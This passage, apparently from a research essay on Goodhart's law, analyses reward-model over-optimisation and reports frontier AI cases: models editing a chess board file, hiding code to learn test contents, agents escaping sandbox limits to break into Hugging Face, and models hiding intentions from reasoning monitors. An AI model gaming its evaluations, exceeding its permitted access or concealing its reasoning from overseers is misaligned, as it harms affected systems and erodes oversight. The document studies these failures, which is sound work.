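Early stopping therefore prevents harm, including a fall from the peak, but increases the shortfall. It makes sense when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. However, if developers underestimate θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the data used to learn the proxy, or from expensive evaluations such as expert judgement. This works best when no rare state matters enormously, because a sample could easily miss such a state and make θ look too small.

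### Training against many possible goals

A stopping rule covers only the points along one route. Karwowski and colleagues also found the behaviour with the best guaranteed reward among all behaviours, by adding to the proxy a penalty that grows with tan θ. This is robust optimisation, in which an agent prepares for the worst of many possible true goals.

A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* had suggested a simpler version, in which an AI makes a change only if it is an improvement under every goal in a varied set. Like the veto that Demski considered, this rule would exclude the ruinous plan in the earlier example with ten possible goals, but it would also let one absurd goal block every useful plan. Developers therefore need some way to decide which goals are plausible.

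Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed judging a proxy by its correlation with the true reward. They start from a reference policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves true reward lower than under the reference policy. A fall in true reward from its peak therefore doesn't count as reward hacking unless it ends below the reference policy's level.

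Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has this correlation. They proved that:

change in true reward ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the increase in the proxy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under that policy.

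The formula splits the true reward into a part that rises and falls with the proxy and a remainder unrelated to it. Raising the proxy by m raises the first part by r × m. In the worst case, the change in behaviour also lowers the remainder, by an amount that depends on how far the agent has moved from the reference policy in ways that don't raise the proxy.

Garrabrant's numbers show how the bound works. The correlation between score and true value is 0.994, and the reference policy is a random pick.

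| Numbers the agent picks from | Actual average true value | Lowest value the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,001 | 499 | 499 |
| Top 100 | 940.5 | 866 |
| Top 10 | 895.5 | 682 |
| Only 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

An agent using the formula would pick from the top 100 and reject the plan to always choose 1,000. Unlike Goldilocks' Law, the formula helps developers find a safe pressure for a given proxy, provided they know r.

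Weaker correlations guarantee a gain only if optimisation is much milder. If scores are normally distributed and r is 0.9, picking from the top 10% guarantees a gain of 0.52 standard deviations, but picking from the top 1% could cause a loss of 1.78. If r is 0.5, even picking from the top half could do slight harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues' version also has such a penalty, but its strength grows much faster as the correlation r weakens. With a standardised proxy, the penalty's strength at r = 0.9 is 0.44 in the older method and 0.48 in the newer one. At r = 0.1, the strengths are 0.99 and 9.9 respectively. Liu and colleagues report that their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the older method in five simulated environments, which is partly to be expected because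 they trained their agents for the worst case. They also report higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that the method is useful.

Developers can estimate r from ordinary behaviour, but a sample may miss the cases that matter most. Someone who checked 100 of Garrabrant's numbers at random would have about a 90% chance of missing 1,000. If they missed it, they would estimate that r was exactly 1 and wrongly conclude from the formula that always choosing 1,000 was safe. The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows, since nothing limits the true reward of actions it never takes.

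Liu and colleagues offer a second version for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features but the weights are unknown. It identifies the weights under which the agent would do worst, so developers can see which mistakes in the proxy would do the most harm. It doesn't protect features they left off the list, which is the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied.

### Changing the proxy along the way

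All of these methods give up some possible value because the proxy stays uncertain. Karwowski and colleagues also considered improving the proxy during training. The agent follows a rough proxy until the stopping rule applies, then asks for a better proxy and a smaller limit on the angle, and continues.

They proved that this process eventually reaches the best behaviour for the true reward, without the true reward ever falling along the way, if repeated requests can bring the proxy as close to the true reward as necessary. The agent needs only a finite number of requests, because the possible behaviours form a shape with a finite number of sides, and beyond some level of accuracy the remaining error is too small to move the agent in a wrong direction. Such a process would remove both harm and shortfall, but it needs a source of information that gets steadily closer to V. If people's answers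 instead lead to a mistaken formal target, T, the agent will reach the best behaviour for T.

Neth's example with happiness and beauty shows the effect of cruder changes. Suppose an agent maximises happiness until beauty falls to 2, at which point true value is 6. People then tell it to maximise beauty instead. True value rises to its maximum of 6.64, then falls as the agent continues, until people notice that happiness is too low and switch back. True value never falls below 6 if they switch each time the neglected feature reaches 2, but it falls to 5.17 if they wait until that feature reaches 1.

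Each time people who change the proxy check what it omits, they use some of the resources needed to measure true value. If each check used up 0.3 units of value, eight checks would use up 2.4 units, which is about the shortfall Neth calculated for the unchanged proxy.

Changing the proxy also works only if people notice the damage in time, can reverse it and can still change the agent's goal. If beauty depended on an ancient forest that the agent had cut down, a new proxy couldn't bring the forest back. An agent that foresaw the change would also have a reason to prevent it, because pursuing a new goal would usually lower its score on the current one.

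## Controlled experiments on over-optimised language models

Every method for limiting optimisation depends on some knowledge of true value. When V is people's judgement of a piece of text, that knowledge is expensive to get. Researchers who study language models have mostly avoided the expense by using a second, larger model in place of the people. They can then measure "true" value as often as they like and see at what point further optimisation starts to lower it.

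### The gold-standard experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, both by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step towards higher scores.

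The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and set the original model's average gold score to 0. Two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The number a reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and b how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

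- For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and has a height of a²/(4b). The gold score is back to 0 at d = a/b, twice as far out.
- For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance. The gold score is back to 0 at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out.

A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. Between the peak and the point where the score returns to 0, the model is worse than at its best but still better than the original. Past that point, the formulas predict a model worse than the original. The table uses invented values, with a = 1 for both methods, b = 0.25 for best-of-n and b = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

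| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 7.4 | 55 | −6.3 | 0 |

Best-of-n sampling would rarely reach the bottom rows of this table, because a KL divergence of 4 takes about 147 answers per question but 16 takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, a divergence of about 10. They had chosen their formula after seeing results for at most 1,000 answers, so it predicted the results at 60,000 without having been chosen to fit them. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

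If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of the gold score, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the language model then writes answers that are far too long. This is consistent with what Kwa and colleagues later suspected, that the errors of real reward models depend on true value.

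### What moved the peak

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked at a higher KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, the value of a was nearly the same for every proxy, and b fell smoothly as proxies got larger. The peak is very sensitive to b. In the invented example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

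More data also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though a and b followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

A KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It kept the language model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

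Yudkowsky expected more capable systems to find smaller loopholes. In these experiments, a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. But this comparison covers only two model sizes, and the researchers thought neither model could deliberately manipulate its proxy.

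The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts what happens if developers replace the proxy during training. Suppose they split training into k equal stages and, for each one, collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each stage add up to d, the gold score becomes d(a − b log d + b log k). The peak is then k times as far out and k times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expected it to fail beyond some number of stages. But if it holds even roughly, the downturn comes from optimising against one fixed proxy for too long, and new labels can postpone it.

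New labels help only if they reflect what people want, which this experiment could not test. When the study asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48, and the best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored a wrong answer above the right one, and the experiment counted the change as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's labels can differ from their intentions and that their experiment leaves out this second source of over-optimisation. The proxies and the gold model may also share mistakes because they are similar neural networks trained on related data. The curves show how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but the gold model also differs from V, so the real peak could come earlier.

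### How far more data can help

Some training methods use people's preferences to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a downturn is better than the evidence for its exact shape. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the downturn and may have made it worse.

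A more recent experiment measured how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, began with a theorem about answers whose true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the average gain in true value is at most:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

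Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The first limit comes from how far the model may move. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. If p is 1, the data limit is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons, 5.4 for a million and 6.5 for a billion. More data always raises the limit, but each increase requires far more data than the last.

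Once K exceeds the data limit, further optimisation brings no more gains, but it doesn't have to do harm. The proxy in the theorem is the expected true value of each answer given all the comparisons, which amounts to the Bayesian correction with a correct prior. When an agent maximises this proxy, the true value it gets levels off and never falls.

That result also bears on a recent claim that reward hacking cannot be avoided. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that every reward reduces complicated human goals to a simple score and so gives some good and bad behaviour the same reward. They call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". But a thousand comparisons are a very narrow bottleneck, and in the theorem they cause a shortfall without making true value fall. For true value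 to fall, the proxy must also be based on a wrong inference from its limited information.

To test the theorem's prediction about data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score rose in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but the square root was a better fit for the larger proxies. The pattern held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

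These results are for the best n, so they show how much a developer can gain by stopping in time but don't measure the loss from continuing. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training the language model, and they used no human judgements.

### Hedging when choosing among answers

Someone who picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n can avoid a fall in true value by choosing a smaller n. Suppose a proxy ranks answers correctly except for its top 5%, which are worthless, and every other answer is worth its rank, from 0 for the lowest to 0.95. The average true value of the chosen answer is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1).

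| Answers compared (n) | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

Choosing from four answers avoids most of the poor ones, but there is still a good chance that none of the four comes from the top 5%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduced HedgeTune, a method for finding this point. It uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the n beyond which true value stops rising. It can also tune "soft" best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores.

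The paper's main theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows true value to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues state that true value can have at most one turning point, however it is related to the proxy. This is too general. For example, answers might be worth 1 if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true value would then rise from 0.40 for one answer to 0.61 for the best of 3, fall to 0.05 for the best of 50, and rise again to 0.63 for the best of 1,000. For best-of-n, the result holds if true value rises with the proxy's ranking and then falls. Otherwise HedgeTune might settle on a low point or a minor peak.

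In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true score at the top of the range. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n, starting from around 50 answers. They also trained small proxies on a larger reward model's labels, as in the gold-standard experiment. Tuning kept true value at its peak in cases where it would otherwise have started to fall. If the proxy was wrong from the start, the best setting was to ignore it.

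Like the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, this method needs information about true value. Its sample may also miss the rare answers that matter most when n is large.

### A proxy that never measured the task

A downturn is less surprising when the reward has nothing to do with the task. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was correct. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%.

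Most of this fall came from missing answers. The model had to end with a line stating "yes" or "no", but it could write only 256 tokens, and the reward kept increasing beyond that length. Its text grew until there was no room for the final line, and the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but this is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, it got one of five right. Sahoo and Shenk did not test the trained model with a higher token limit, so the experiment can't show whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of space.

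Whether the training run lowers or raises V, and by how much, depends on how people value a missing answer compared with a wrong one. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the average falls from 0.10 to about 0.03. If a wrong answer is worth −2 instead, the average rises from −0.30 to about 0, because the original model was guessing and the trained one mostly gives no useful answer.

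Sahoo and Shenk also claim to prove that withholding an answer is the best response to a reward like theirs. Their proof has the same gap as Shin's theorem. It assumes that answering doesn't affect the features that earn reward, but then the reward is the same whether or not the model answers. Answering lowers the reward only when the answer takes up space that rewarded text could fill, as it did here.

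### When hacking begins and how far it spreads

Many developers now use an AI judge or an automatic test as the reward. A judge makes mistakes even before a model is trained against it, so a wrong answer that it accepts is not necessarily evidence of hacking. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a stricter standard for training runs in which an AI judge supplies the only reward. It sorts exploits into families and counts a family as exploited only if the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts rises at least 5 percentage points above the starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

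Developers may be able to predict roughly when hacking will start. *SimHack* (2026) reports that simulations fitted to some training runs also captured how the onset shifted in runs with other model sizes, learning rates, prompt orders or numbers of attempts per prompt. The researchers recommend the method for comparing the risk of different training plans, not for reproducing a run in detail.

Capability seems to matter more in these settings than it did in the 2022 comparison of two model sizes. In the coding environment from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models visibly hacked only if they had also developed a measurable ability to reason about their evaluator, including predicting what it would accept and noticing where that differed from the real task. Both the ability and the hacking appeared only above a certain model size. Training models to follow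 instructions seemed to strengthen the ability, while safety training partly kept them from using it to hack. A model that passes a test for hacking may therefore still have the skills needed to hack.

A model that learns to hack one task may hack others. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers trained a model on number puzzles that it had to solve by writing code, in an environment with exploitable checks. When given two other sets of coding problems, the model interfered with the checks in one set in a way it had learned during training, and used a kind of shortcut it had never encountered before in the other. So it had learned something more general than a single trick. But the researchers had deliberately made the new environments very similar to the old one, and all of them were graded coding tasks.

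One proposed remedy directs the hacking into a separate set of added parameters, called an adapter, which developers can then remove. In one comparison, a model trained only on ordinary coding problems did better than one trained with this method, and hacked no more than the original model. Its training included an unexploitable version of one of the two test environments, which may have given it an advantage. Still, its success suggests that preventing a model from learning to hack can be easier than removing the behaviour later.

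Wang and colleagues believe that hacking can spread much further. According to their survey, models that learn harmless-looking shortcuts may come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. They may then hide their intentions or only pretend to accept their training, and this behaviour can survive later safety training. Such a change would go beyond Goodhart's curse as Yudkowsky defined it, because the harm would no longer depend on searching for high scores on the original proxy. Misconduct in tasks that nobody is grading is much stronger evidence of such a change than hacking that spreads from one coding test to another.

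### Repairing known failures

Other experiments suggest that developers can train some of this behaviour away. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this task to AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model. Five agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on several benchmarks.

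For reward hacking, one of the ten failures, the agents worked to improve scores on benchmarks that included opportunities to tamper with a grading rubric. The researchers then tested the results on a benchmark the agents had not seen, a set of text-adventure games in which earning points conflicts with behaving ethically. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark.

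The method they reported for reward hacking lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 10 points. It still passed the check for lost abilities, which could only detect falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents were themselves trying to maximise a proxy, since benchmarks only approximate good behaviour. When they optimised a single benchmark, the proxy failed. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. On the benchmark it optimised, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed the gap by 2% and widened it by 12%.

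In the main experiments, the agents maximised a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which multiplies the improvements together. A method therefore scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. This resembles the veto that Demski considered for combining possible goals. To test whether higher scores still meant better behaviour, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the ranking and ran an automated audit on the resulting models. In the audit, one AI invents difficult situations and a judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

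| Method's position in the ranking | Deception (lower is safer) | Prompt injection (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Behaviour improved a great deal up to the middle of the ranking and then changed little. The slight rise for deception at the top is well within the margin of error. Optimisation over this range therefore produced no clear downturn, though the researchers caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the improvement had stopped or only slowed. The audit is also a proxy, although no agent had optimised it.

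The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even without cheating, picking the best of about 150 noisy results makes the winning score too high on average.

These repairs are evidence that proxy exploitation can be reduced after it appears, but they provide much less evidence about failures that nobody has noticed. The researchers chose each unseen benchmark to test the same underlying mechanism as the benchmarks the agents optimised. For example, they regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and did not expect a repair for one to fix the other. The results therefore show that a repair can carry over to new situations, but they do not show that it can carry over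 to new kinds of failure.

The experiment also did not test whether the repairs would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Yudkowsky's argument would predict trouble there, because a stronger search could reach flaws that the repairs had left behind. Without a benchmark for those flaws, the agents would have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier ones, so that developers could build the benchmarks in advance.

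## What frontier AI systems have done in training and testing

In controlled experiments, researchers choose the proxy and can usually compare it with something closer to true value, but developers of frontier systems (the most capable AI models at any given time) often can't. Most of the public evidence about these systems comes from cases where somebody noticed that a model had scored well without doing the task as intended.

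In a case close to Yudkowsky's original idea, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often in early 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, recounts OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave answers that mentioned mischievous creatures higher scores than similar answers that didn't. Training on those scores made the mentions more frequent. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train new models, which spread the habit further. Repeated selection was enough to magnify a small error in the score, without any model planning it. The habit did little damage and was easy to notice.

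In most other recent cases, models have worked out how a test will score them and then looked for a way around the task.

### Rates of cheating in 2025 and 2026

Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the experiment's results, and Rogero's survey collects the other figures in this table.

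| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Chess against Stockfish | Attempted a hack in 36% of runs |
| o3 | Chess against Stockfish | Hacked in 88% of runs, and never won fairly |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An early version of MirrorCode | Attempted a hack in about 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, a coding test | Retrieved a known answer in 63% of its successes |
| Various coding agents | Real users' coding sessions | Severe misconduct in nearly 2% |

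These figures don't form a trend, because only the two chess results come from the same test and the others count different things. An AI auditor judged the SWE-bench Pro results. The last row, which covers misconduct such as overstating success or weakening a review process, at least shows that the problem also occurs outside tests.

Developers also describe cheating in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's tests and known faults. They often change the tests between models, so rates in successive cards are hard to compare. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of work by the testing organisation METR, mentions an Anthropic card that described an agent widening a confidence interval to make a cheated solution "look plausible" to a human reviewer. According to the summary, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours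 or more involved cheating.

Studies comparing several models differ on whether more capable ones cheat more often. Rogero cites two in which more capable models generally did cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. A third study found that more capable models cheated less.

Differences in test difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. The survey cites evidence that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may start when the tasks get harder. Suppose a model cheats on half the tasks it can't solve and on none of the others. If it can solve 60% of a test, it cheats on 20% of the tasks. A better model that can solve 90% cheats on only 5%. On a harder test, of which the better model can solve 40%, the rate rises to 30%, although the model is no more likely to cheat when stuck. Developers keep writing harder tests, so the reported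 rate could stay high indefinitely even if cheating on any fixed test disappears.

The ways AI systems game their tasks have changed more clearly than how often they do it. In one early experiment, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge would think the claw had grasped it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers online, with two documented successes and sixteen failures. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, a site that hosts software, their agents tried other commands. Part of the change comes from the tools models now have. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that an agent able to run code has many more unintended ways to solve a task.

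Instructions against reward hacking have helped surprisingly little. In tests that METR published in 2025, a model reward hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt. Asking it to use only methods the designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%, while adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended mostly on how METR treated cheating.

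| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to judge it. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it cautions that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate.

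METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times its lowest, so treating the raw score as a measure of ability would greatly overstate what the model can do. Smith's article *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives the corresponding estimates for GPT-5.4, an earlier model, as 13 hours and 5.7 hours, a factor of only 2.3. The comparison suggests that the gap is widening, but the article is AI-generated, and METR does not consider any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

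METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Excluding the cheated runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Gao and colleagues could always check their gold score, but here the cheating removed much of the evidence about true ability. Methods that stop optimisation when true value begins to fall would have the same problem.

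### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways around both restrictions and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents responsible ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

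Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

METR's investigation suggests that the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports, such as one in Fortune (2026), said that they did it to get the answers to the test, but agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags within hours of setting up the board. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness.

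OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and days of further effort did not raise their scores. OpenAI confirms this, though its account puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents made mistakes.

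The agents caused harm, and true value fell below its starting point. If they had given up on their tasks, they would have scored nothing, but they wouldn't have broken into anything either.

### How much of this was Goodhart's curse

The best evidence for Goodhart's curse comes from training. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training then reinforced the cheating, because developers were selecting for a high score and cheating was one way to get it. METR did not investigate how the cheating arose, so this part relies on OpenAI's analysis alone.

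Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training on task success gives models goals based on success, and treats the attack as a textbook case. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives this argument some support. Rogero reports that the researchers trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. Training seems to have moved o3 some way towards Turner's agent that seeks high grades.

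But some of these agents did things that an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. METR describes agents that ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their assigned tasks altogether. These findings don't fit what Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune shortly after the attack, which was that the model never departed from the goal it was set.

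Imitation and cooperation explain this part better. OpenAI had trained models to work with other agents in some settings, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those on the board were mostly already looking for ways to cheat, so this rate doesn't apply to agents in general. Some agents that found the board refused to take part.

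A later, better-controlled experiment may show the same influence. In November 2026, Newsroom America, an automated news site, reported that 94% of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. If the underlying preprint holds up, one successful exploit can greatly increase the rate of cheating without any change to the score.

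Impossible tasks also contributed to the incident. Before it, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent with such a task could not raise its score honestly, however capable it was. This still fits Goodhart's curse, because the proxy gave no credit for recognising that a task was impossible and stopping, but developers can find and correct this fault.

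The agents were also running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The training score alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model will attempt this kind of attack. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven attackers instead of 700, but even one could share an exploit if the other agents could still read its messages.

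### A bad choice of metrics, or something deeper

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks the incident reflects choices developers could change. In an October 2026 column in The Korea Times, *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, he blames relentless training on narrow measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He suspects that retraining the same large model on one such measure after another distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he says nobody can know this for sure. He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and applications confined to particular fields, such as law.

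The Hugging Face evidence supports much of this diagnosis. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists conditions that make unintended hacking more likely:

- The task is difficult or impossible.
- Only the final answer counts.
- The agents have a wide range of tools.
- The score ignores harm to others.

Developers can change all four. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task, and is rewarding models that stop safely when a task is broken. Sources in Rogero's survey generally agree that harder-to-exploit tests reduce cheating.

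Acemoglu's remedies are less convincing as a complete solution. Retrieving a flag is already a very simple metric, and that was part of the problem. A more complicated score that included damage to other companies would have been better. A narrow field doesn't prevent proxy failure either. Rogero describes models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans, which learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. However, a model confined to reading scans can't break into another company, so Acemoglu's proposal could limit harm even if it didn't prevent proxy failure.

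HeadTopics' *AI報酬ハッキングの深刻化とアライメント課題の根本的難題*, a Japanese summary of a late-2026 WIRED article, reports that hardly any researchers believe alignment can be completely solved, and that researchers see it as a hard philosophical problem, not just a bug. It also explains that a rule against cheating can backfire, because training rewards a model for ignoring the rule if nobody notices the cheating.

The survey of opinion, even if accurate, is about solving alignment completely, which is a much higher standard than preventing disasters like this one. The point about undetected cheating is more useful because it gives a reason for the problem to persist. Developers can penalise only the exploits they catch, so training may favour undetected ones. Rogero cites evidence of this from models that write out their reasoning. When developers included a monitor of that reasoning in the training signal,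 models could learn to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

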